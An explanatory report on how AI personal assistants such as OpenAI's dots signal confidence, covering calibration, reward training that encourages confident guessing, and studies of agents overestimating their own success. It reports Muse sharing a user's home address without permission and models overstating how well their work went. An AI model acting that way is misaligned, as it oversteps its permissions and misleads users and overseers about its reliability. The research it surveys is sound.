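# How AI personal assistants show confidence and explain recommendations, and how this affects users' decisions

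## What can a personal assistant be uncertain about, and what would it mean to say so?

An AI personal assistant is an AI system that advises one user and can act for that user, for example by booking, buying, messaging or filtering. The main difference from a chatbot that only answers questions is that a chatbot's user can still decide not to act on a bad answer, whereas an assistant with access to a mailbox and a payment card may already have acted on its mistake. How much to delegate therefore depends on how likely the assistant is to be right. Users mostly have to judge that from the percentages, labels, hedging phrases, highlighted text or questions the assistant shows them, which are all called *confidence signals*.

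### What assistants do in late 2026

OpenAI launched personal agents called dots on 29 September 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, they run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, each has its own cloud computer and browser, and they can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December, OpenAI announced that it was extending dots to ChatGPT's cheaper Plus plan. Dots also start work unprompted. In an example from the announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Competitors include Meta's Muse and Booking.com's travel agent, Lola, which can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*).

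The companies require human approval at certain points. According to OpenAI, as reported by TechSpot, a dot's unsolicited background research uses read-only tools, which cannot send messages or alter connected apps, and purchases need the user's consent. Voorhees, in *OpenAI’s Dots*, a hands-on account from the launch week, found that his dot started with only its own virtual computer and asked permission when a task called for another tool. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that users of the new payment system review the items, see the total, pick a card, and approve with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. A newer activity view, which Ortiz (2026) covers in *Dots opens up*, lets users monitor, stop or redirect background tasks.

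An approval screen of this sort shows the items the assistant is about to buy, the total and the card, but not how likely it is that the purchase is the right one. This omission will matter more if agents eventually get more control over purchases, which Steele reports is OpenAI's aim.

Suppose a user has a meeting in Denver on Tuesday morning and asks her assistant to pick and book a flight for Monday evening. She also asks for advice about a colleague she finds difficult, who has emailed "Noted. We can talk when you're back" in response to her proposal. She wants to know whether to reply now or leave it.

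### Four kinds of uncertainty

Calling software "uncertain" is shorthand for saying that the data available to it leaves more than one answer open, so any answer it gives should carry a probability below 100%. In the Denver case, at least four things are uncertain.

The simplest kind of uncertainty is about whether a fact is true, such as whether a 6:40 flight is still scheduled for 6:40 or whether the fare covers a checked bag. These questions have answers before the user books, and the assistant can look them up, though the page it reads may be out of date.

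An assistant can be uncertain about what the user wants, which it can't look up in a timetable. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, distinguish two kinds of this uncertainty. Their position paper is about assistants in the home and reports no experiment, but the distinction also applies to travel. An assistant may have too little data about a person (epistemic uncertainty), or the person's choices may really vary (aleatoric uncertainty). Suppose the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user prefers a nonstop flight to a cheaper connection. If it has seen only two of her trips, that figure is mostly a guess from other people's habits, and asking what she usually prefers would improve it. If it has seen forty trips, and she flew nonstop on twenty-four of them, the figure reflects how her own choices vary. Asking about her usual preference would then waste her time, though asking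 about this particular trip might still help. If a person has no settled preference, An and colleagues suggest that the assistant stop trying to infer one and choose the option that is easiest to reverse.

An assistant could be right about the timetable and the user's taste and still fail to book her a seat. *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 United Airlines announced it would block third-party AI agents from booking tickets for travellers, the first US airline to do so. United cited data security and federal rules, including one requiring passengers to confirm in person that their bags contain no banned items. According to TechSpot, Amazon had already blocked Muse's attempts to shop, arguing that the agent failed to identify itself properly. Websites can also block agents by accident, and OpenAI asks them to guard against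 this in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Even when an action goes through, it can have results nobody wanted. United's statement mentions unintended purchases, account changes and spent miles, and TechSpot reports that Muse, without permission, gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace and invited them over.

The last kind of uncertainty is about what another person thinks or intends. A colleague who replies "Noted" might be irritated or in a hurry, or might just write that way. This kind differs from the others because the colleague has the answer, so the assistant can't get it by asking the user or checking a database. The assistant has only one side of a correspondence as evidence, the colleague has not agreed to be interpreted, and nobody may ever find out which reading was correct. How well assistants make such judgements is a separate empirical question.

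Suppose the assistant displays "51% confident" beside the flight. It might be 95% sure of the flight details, 60% sure that she would choose this flight, and 90% sure that the booking will go through. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90, or about 51%. But 60% on the flight details and 95% on her preference would give the same product. In the first case the useful step is to ask her, and in the second it is to check the airline's site. If the booking were the doubtful part, she might need a link to book the flight herself. The single figure doesn't show which of these she needs. Including the chance that the colleague is annoyed would make the figure even less useful, because that has no bearing on whether the flight is a good one.

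An and colleagues make a similar complaint about a generic "I am 72% confident". They want the assistant to say what evidence it has or lacks, with messages such as "I have not observed what you prefer when guests are present." For the Denver flight, the assistant might say that the fare came from the airline's site this morning, that choosing a nonstop was a guess based on two earlier trips, and that this airline may refuse the booking. This tells the user what to do next, but it is longer than a percentage, and experiments are needed to test whether people read it or decide better because of it.

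### Calibration and discrimination

Even for one kind of uncertainty, stated probabilities can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should prove right. *Discrimination* is how well it assigns higher confidence to claims that turn out right than to those that turn out wrong.

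An assistant's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant answers 100 questions about flights, attaches "70%" to every answer, and gets 70 right, its calibration is perfect. But the percentages are nearly useless as a guide because they don't help the user tell which 30 answers are wrong.

The Brier score measures both qualities in one number. Each answer's score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability that the answer is right and *y* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. An answer stated at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who says 50% about everything scores 0.25 each time. Over many answers, overstating or understating confidence makes the average score worse. If the true chance of being right is 70%, stating *q* gives an average score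 of 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest at *q* = 0.7.

Here are three imaginary assistants that give the same 100 answers, 70 of them right, and differ only in the confidence they attach.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Right answers | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.210 |
| B | 90% on 60 answers, 40% on the other 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | 0.150 |
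| C | 99% on the same 60, 80% on the same 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | 0.219 |

A and B are equally well calibrated, but B scores better because it picks out 40 answers that deserve a second look. C sorts the answers exactly as B does, but it scores slightly worse than A, which doesn't sort them at all. This is because of C's *overconfidence*, which means that its stated confidence is higher than its actual success rate. C's stated confidence averages about 91%, but its success rate is 70%.

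With 70% of answers right, the score for any set of 100 starts at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Discrimination lowers the score. B's two groups of answers succeed at 90% and 40% against an overall 70%, which subtracts 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Miscalibration raises the score, and for C it adds 0.6 × 0.09² + 0.4 × 0.4², or about 0.069. A developer can often correct miscalibration afterwards by mapping C's "99%" to 90% and its "80%" to 40%. Relabelling can't fix A's lack of discrimination, because all its answers carry the same label.

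All of this requires someone to eventually learn the outcome, which is easier for some of the four kinds of uncertainty than for others. Flight times and completed bookings are easy to check. Preferences are harder, because a user who accepts the suggested flight may have wanted it or may just have wanted to stop searching. For the colleague's mood, there is often no outcome to check, so an assistant could attach 70% to such readings for years without anyone being able to tell whether it was calibrated.

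A single user will struggle to check an assistant's calibration, even when she can easily see whether each answer was right. Suppose she records ten answers that the assistant gave with 90% confidence, and eight were right. If such answers are right 90% of the time, she would get exactly eight out of ten about 19% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, she would get that result about 23% of the time, so she can hardly tell from her record which rate is the true one. Evidence on calibration has to come from people who can test an assistant on hundreds of questions.

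An answer full of "probably" and "it may be worth checking" sounds careful even if its doubts are misplaced. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) rightly distinguishes hedging, which is a way of communicating, from calibration, which can be checked only by comparing the assistant's expressed confidence with outcomes.

### Trust, reliance and how researchers measure them

A confidence signal is supposed to change what people do. Researchers in human factors distinguish *trust*, an attitude towards the assistant, from *reliance*, acting on its output. People often avoid relying on assistants they don't trust. The cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz, for example, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but does not trust any of the commercial agents with his email or bank details. But people can also rely on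 an assistant they don't trust. The Denver user may have serious doubts about her assistant and still approve the flight because the fare expires at midnight. A survey would then show low trust even though she bought the ticket.

Reliance is *appropriate* when the user follows the assistant where it is right and rejects it where it is wrong. *Overreliance* means following it when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. None of these can be read off behaviour alone, and Biswas and Lin give a good illustration of why. They analysed conversations between people and chatbots and found 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The other 71.3% went ahead without a visible check. It would be easy to call that overreliance, but the logs do not show how many of the answers were correct,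 or whether the user quietly looked something up in another window. (A language model did the sorting, and in samples of 200 a human reader agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" ones.)

Researchers usually measure the effect of a confidence signal in an experiment, using questions whose answers they already know. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Some participants see the advice with a confidence signal and others see it without one, so that any difference in the second answers comes from the signal. When the answers are numbers, researchers can compute a *weight of advice*, which is how far the participant moves toward the advice as a share of the gap between the first answer and the advice. Someone who first guesses that a fare will reach $300, sees a forecast of $400 and settles on $350 has a weight of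 0.5. When the answers are choices, the informative cases are those in which the person and the AI disagree at first.

In an invented example, a participant working alone gets 65 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and an AI gets 70. They agree on 65 questions, 50 of them correctly. Of the 35 disagreements, the AI is right in 20 and the participant in 15. Copying the AI every time would raise the participant's score from 65 to 70. Perfectly appropriate reliance, which means switching to the AI's answer only in the 20 disagreements where it is right, would raise it to 85.

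Suppose the participant switches to the AI's answer in 21 of the 35 disagreements. If the switches are spread evenly across the disagreements, 12 correct a mistake and 9 create one, for a final score of 68, which is worse than copying. If a good confidence signal helps the participant choose when to switch, so that 17 switches correct a mistake and 4 create one, the score is 78. The participant relies on the AI equally often in both cases. An experiment that reports only that people followed the AI more often, or trusted it more, therefore has not shown that they decided better.

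The design fits some of the assistant's work much better than the rest. It makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, which few do when they ask an assistant to find a flight. It also leaves the final action to the person. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on reliance has generally assumed this, because users used to have to act for themselves. The paper examines 695 documented incidents with deployed agents and concludes that what people can see, stop or undo depends heavily on how much the agent completes between the points where a person is involved. That amount depends on choices made at deployment as well as on the model's quality. If an assistant books a flight before reporting back, the user has no chance to give a second answer for researchers to record. The design also doesn't work for the colleague's email,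 because researchers cannot mark a reading of it right or wrong without asking the colleague.

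## How well can an assistant tell when it will be wrong?

The language models behind these assistants produce text and have no built-in gauge of reliability, so developers have to estimate a figure like the "51% confident" beside the Denver flight. They can use the probabilities of the words a model generates, run the same question several times to see whether the answers agree, or ask the model for a number. None of these methods directly measures the chance that an answer is right.

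### Three ways to get an estimate

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A developer can estimate how likely an answer is to be correct by averaging the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if the tokens in "6:40" have an average probability of 92%, the estimated chance that this answer is correct is 92%.

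The probability a model gives its words measures how predictable the wording was, given the text before it. If "6:40 pm", "18:40" and "twenty to seven" were equally likely, each would get about a third of the probability and look doubtful, even though all three mean the same time. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a wrong answer can look certain. Suppose the reasoning mixes up two airports and ends with "so the last nonstop leaves at". The next few tokens are then nearly certain, because the mistake has already happened. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model typically committed to an answer while reasoning, which inflated the probability of the final words. Outsiders often can't see these probabilities for commercial models, though a company building an assistant on its own model can.

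To use agreement instead, a developer runs the question ten times with some randomness in the choice of words. If eight runs give 6:40 and two give 7:15, the estimate for 6:40 is 80%. This measures how stable the answer is, provided the developer has a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. It is good at exposing guesses, since a model that invents a flight number will often invent a different one next time. It can't expose a mistake the model makes every time. If all ten runs use the same out-of-date timetable, they will agree even if the time is wrong. Ten runs also take about ten times as much computing as one, and the method doesn't suit actions such as bookings, which the assistant should carry out only once. If all ten runs said the colleague who wrote "Noted" was annoyed, that would show only that the model interprets such emails consistently.

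Asking an assistant to state its confidence as a number takes little computation, works on any model, and can cover questions such as whether a booking will go through. But the number is itself generated text and may partly reflect the wording of the request. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test of these numbers. It put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were physical puzzles or fiddly arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

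Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says "25%" gets an average Brier score (the squared gap between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better) of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, even though they got between 55% and 69% of the questions right, because they were too confident in their wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and gave nearly every answer a probability of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%.

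The Brier score also rewards knowing more answers, so *calibration error* is worth checking separately. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and success rate across the bands. The volunteer had the smallest gap, at 5 percentage points, against 7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though one person's result is weak evidence about people in general. Still, the best models of early 2026 could give sensible confidence estimates for quiz answers. On the unknowable questions they tended to state 25% confidence, which was, if anything, too low.

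### Why training can reward sounding sure

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right. A guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should always guess. Adding "I'm certain" to the guess doesn't lower the score, because confidence isn't scored. Mehul Damani, quoted in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, says that as a result "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure."

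Training on people's preferences can add to the problem. During training, developers often score responses with a *reward model*, which predicts how much human raters would like them. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) cites earlier research showing that these models give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, regardless of their quality.

Damani and colleagues used right-or-wrong scoring to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 40% to 63%. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

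### A reward that makes honesty pay

Damani and colleagues then changed the score. The model has to give both an answer and a confidence *q*, and it earns

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the old reward minus the Brier penalty. A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% but only −0.01 at 10%.

If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

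*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* = *p* and otherwise lowers the reward, so the model does best by stating the true probability, *p*. Its average reward is then *p*², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness part is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer to every question and stating 0% confidence.

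The table compares this reward with the alternatives. "Discrimination" here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Where the confidence figure comes from | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Discrimination, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other topics | Discrimination, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
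| Ordinary training, then asking for a number | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, word probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary training, plus a separate model that predicts errors | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Training with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier penalty fixed much of this problem with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1% on HotpotQA with the penalty, 63.0% without). Word probabilities separated right from wrong HotpotQA answers slightly better, but were far too high. Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty only cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

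The improvement is much smaller on questions that differ from those used in training. A calibration error of 0.21 means that stated confidence still differs from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. This matters for personal assistants because people ask them about all kinds of subjects.

The method can also backfire. Under the old reward, attempting a question with a 20% chance of success earned 0.2 on average. Under the new one it earns 0.2², or 0.04, which is barely more than the zero available for nonsense labelled 0%. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a search tool this way, and its accuracy on one set of factual questions was 22.3%, against 43.1% under ordinary training. Its calibration error meanwhile looked excellent, at 0.09 instead of 0.53. They got a better compromise from a reward in which any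 right answer beats any wrong one, however modest the wrong one is. That version scored 45.5% on accuracy and 0.30 on calibration error. (Honest reporting stays optimal under it only if confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones carry equal weight.)

*ConfTuner* addresses the same problem by fine-tuning with a version of the Brier score. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (October 2026) reports further gains, even on models already trained with the Brier penalty. It also reports that the untreated base models were substantially overconfident on both mathematics and factual questions.

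### Small errors over many steps

To book the Denver flight, the assistant has to read the calendar, pick the airport, search, compare fares, enter the passenger's name, choose a bag allowance, pay, and so on. If there are ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 90% chance overall, each step needs to succeed about 99% of the time.

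Overconfidence also compounds over the steps of a task. Suppose an assistant estimates a 99% chance of getting each of ten steps right, but the true chance is 95%. It would then calculate a 90% chance of getting the whole task right, when the true chance is about 60%.

The steps in a task are seldom independent. One misread date can make every later step wrong, so failures cluster in a few tasks and more of the others go perfectly. With ten steps at 95% each, the chance of getting all ten right could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the failures overlap. Agents can also notice a mistake and go back. Multiplying the chances for each step therefore doesn't give a reliable figure for the whole task, and researchers have instead asked agents to estimate it.

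### Agents judging their own work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software projects and automated tests check whether the changes work. Another copy of the same model estimated the probability of success before, during and after the work. Beforehand, this copy could read the project but not run code. During the work it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. In one version, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

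| When the estimate was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After finishing, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its tasks and GPT's during 71%, but it fell about as much on tasks that went on to succeed as on tasks that failed. A user could therefore have learned almost nothing from the drop about whether a task would succeed.

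Seeing the finished work didn't improve the estimates either. Discrimination was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the task and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it. With only 100 tasks these differences could be chance, but discrimination was lower after the task for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts from how hard the problem was. In one task, the estimate beforehand was 45%, with a correct warning that the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After the change was written, the estimate rose to 82%, but the change failed.

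Telling the estimator to look for bugs lowered all the confidence estimates. GPT's estimates fell equally on good and bad work, so relabelling could have had the same effect. Relabelling GPT's ordinary estimates cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it leaves discrimination at 0.58, so the corrected estimates would mostly be near 35%. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on the failures, which would be a real improvement, but the sample is again too small to be sure.

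Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work started, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

These models date from late 2025, and the tasks were hard for them. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks could keep reporting 77% confidence and look well calibrated without being any better at identifying which tasks it failed. As agents improve, average overconfidence may therefore disappear while users remain unable to tell which work needs checking.

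*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether AI agents can predict their own success as they work. Ten models each attempted 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command) per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which at first made their estimates better at distinguishing those tasks from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and by the later steps their estimates distinguished the two groups less well than at the start.

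This appears to conflict with the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues saw in Claude, but they tested a different Claude model and had a separate copy of it check the work for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may depend on which model or copy is asked, and how. In both studies, working through a task usually did little to help a model recognise that it was failing.

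Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model could do half of them. Each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. All the models chose sensibly given their estimates of their chance of success, but those estimates were too high, so they earned less than they could have.

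If that holds generally, better estimates would lead to better actions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives reason to doubt it. The study raised the penalty for wrong answers on mathematics, science and other exam questions. The models' stated confidence stayed the same, as it should, since a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right. But a higher penalty should make a model decline more questions. If the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a right one, a model should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. The models did not decline questions accordingly. An assistant might therefore report reasonable doubt about a purchase and make it anyway.

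Another approach, used in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, is to train a small separate model on the record of everything the agent did, instead of relying on what the agent states. That record includes warning signs such as unstable decisions and sudden swings in confidence. Across eight benchmarks, this approach beat strong alternatives on both calibration and discrimination.

### Searching, running code and guessing at hidden facts

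Personal assistants spend much of their time looking things up, and Xuan and colleagues found that web search made a small model more confident in its wrong answers. They tested the model answering from memory, with a tool, and with a tool after training to use it, and looked only at questions it got wrong in all three conditions. With web search, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% to 95% on one set of factual questions and from 86% to 97% on another. With a tool that runs computer code, average confidence in wrong answers to mathematics problems fell, for example from 97% to 89% on one set.

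Their explanation is that code often fails visibly, with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, so the model treats finding a page as finding the answer. They didn't test this directly, and the comparison used only a 3-billion-parameter model, so the effect may be smaller in the models behind commercial assistants. Search also made the model right much more often (43% against 16% on the first set), so switching it off would be a poor remedy. Although 89% confidence in wrong answers is high, the distinction is useful for the Denver trip. Finding a fare on a web page is like the search case, because an old price looks the same as a current one. Submitting the booking is more like running code, because the airline's system returns either a confirmation number or an error.

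The colleague's mood is different because no tool will reveal it. Joshi's experiment is a rare test of confidence about something another player conceals. He used a variant of chess in which each player can secretly move royal status from the king to another piece, and wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The game log recorded its actual location.

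Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures where it had estimated at least a 50% chance that the captured piece was the royal one, and it was right once. Other models did better, from 2 out of 14 for GPT-5 mini to 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these samples are tiny.

The figure of 1 in 62 needs some care because Flash-Lite, which also came last in *ConfidenceBench*, is an unusually bad case. Captured pieces are also a skewed sample, because a piece that is easy to take is less likely to be the hidden royal one. And the task may have been close to impossible, because even a tracking program with full access to the game's internal state didn't reliably beat an even spread of guesses against this opponent, which was a simple program. But if nobody could work out the answer, the model should have spread the probability thinly over all the pieces instead of putting more than half on one.

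Joshi also describes a game in which the model gave a 70% chance that the opponent's royal piece was on one square and 20% that it was on another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece happened to be the royal one, so the model won. Anyone judging by the result would have credited the model with reading the opponent correctly. Similarly, if the user waits a day on the assistant's advice and the colleague turns out to be friendly, that doesn't show that the assistant understood the email.

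### What the developers' rules require

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* announced the first version of the Model Spec, a document on how the company's models should behave, and listed "Express uncertainty" among the defaults. That version ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Damani and colleagues' reward gives the same order. If confident means 90%, hedged means 50%, and no answer scores zero, the five outcomes score 0.99, 0.75, 0, −0.25 and −0.81.

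By February 2025 the rule was a guideline, according to the list in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which means that users and developers could override it. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI (2025) says that an assistant can reduce the harm from its mistakes by expressing uncertainty, controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. An update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

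Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and reasoning. It should acknowledge when it is unsure or doesn't know, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

To measure how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 test conversations covering the parts that apply to text and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the responses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These scores cover all kinds of rules, from tone to safety, but not agents acting with tools. A grader reading a single response can check only whether it contains a suitable caveat, not whether its confidence is calibrated. *SpecEval* (2025), an independent test of 16 models from six developers, found gaps of up to 20% between the published rules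 and the models' behaviour, also across all kinds of rules.

Direct measurements of calibration have produced mixed results. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to meeting Anthropic's standard, with slight underconfidence on all four types of question. When the older Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed its own finished programming work, it estimated a 61% success rate, but the actual rate was 27%.

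Neither *ConfidenceBench* nor any of these agent studies includes a model released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which runs OpenAI's dots. Newer models may not be better calibrated. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence about single programming tasks fell as Claude models became more capable, but they found no such trend for OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came last in *ConfidenceBench*, was one of the newest Google models in the test.

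## Do people decide better when the assistant states its confidence?

Suppose a user has 100 decisions to make. On her own she would get 60 right, and her assistant would get 70 right. The assistant labels 50 of its recommendations "high confidence", and 45 of those are right. It labels the other 50 "low confidence", and 25 of those are right. If she follows the high-confidence recommendations and decides the rest herself, still getting 60% of them right, she gets 45 + 30 = 75 right, more than either would alone.

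If the labels carry no information, the assistant is right 70% of the time whatever the label. The same policy then gives 35 + 30 = 65, so she would do better to ignore the labels and follow every recommendation.

The table adds two more cases.

| Assistant right on "high" cases | Assistant right on "low" cases | User alone right on "low" cases | Total right if she always follows | Total right if she follows only "high" |
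|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 60% | 70 | 75 |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 70 | 65 |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 70 | 70 |
| 90% | 40% | 60% | 65 | 75 |

The third row has the same assistant and the same good labels as the first. The user may still get 60 of the 100 cases right on her own, but the cases that are hard for the assistant are also hard for her. The gain from using the labels, compared with always following the assistant, is the number of "low" cases multiplied by the difference between her accuracy and the assistant's on those cases. This is 50 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 5 decisions in the first row and zero in the third.

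In the last row the assistant is less accurate overall, but the total is still 75, because the assistant is worse only on cases she decides herself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes the general point that a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The Denver traveller knows better than her assistant whether she minds a connection, so if the assistant labels its confidence in that choice "low", she has good reason to make the choice herself. She knows no more than the assistant about whether the fare includes a checked bag, so a "low" label there helps only if it prompts her to look at the airline's site.

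### Advice with and without a confidence signal

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) compared people who saw an AI's advice and its confidence with people who saw only the advice, and got a result like the one in the third row. Participants trusted the AI more when its confidence was high, as they should, but their decisions were no more accurate. The paper suggests that people also found the AI's low-confidence cases hard, so their own judgement was no better than the AI's. When the AI's confidence was high, they seldom disagreed with it anyway.

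*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that people who saw the AI's predictions were more accurate than people who worked alone, and people who also saw its uncertainty were more accurate still. The improvement from adding uncertainty was much smaller than the improvement from the predictions and was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), so the study is only weak evidence that showing uncertainty helps.

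Showing an assistant's confidence may improve people's sense of when they are right more than it improves their decisions. In the 2023 experiment, participants' own confidence tracked their accuracy best when they saw the AI's uncertainty. *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, in which 458 people classified images, found that AI advice can make people overconfident and that showing the AI's certainty reduces this effect. This could be valuable even if the decision stays the same. For instance, a traveller who knows her booking may be wrong may pay for a refundable fare.

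One reason for the small effect on accuracy is that people weigh the AI's confidence against their own. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that appropriate reliance on an AI was linked to appropriate self-confidence. A user who is 95% sure of a wrong answer will reasonably reject advice marked 80%, even if that 80% is well calibrated.

### What happens when the label is wrong

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI artificial intelligence conference, 2026) tested confidence labels that were sometimes misleading. In the study, 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot test got about 26% right.

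The researchers called eight puzzles "calibrated" because the advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They called seven "miscalibrated" because the advice was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The advice on the other five had medium confidence. After the advice, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

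They also scored two kinds of mistake: dropping a right answer for wrong advice, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Each score compares the odds of the mistake with the odds of the better response, so a score of 1 means the two were equally common.

| | Calibrated cases | Miscalibrated cases | High label | Medium label | Low label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
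| Rejecting right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

People who started with the right answer kept it more often than not, even when wrong advice came with high confidence. The larger problem was that people who started with a wrong answer mostly rejected right advice when it was labeled low-confidence.

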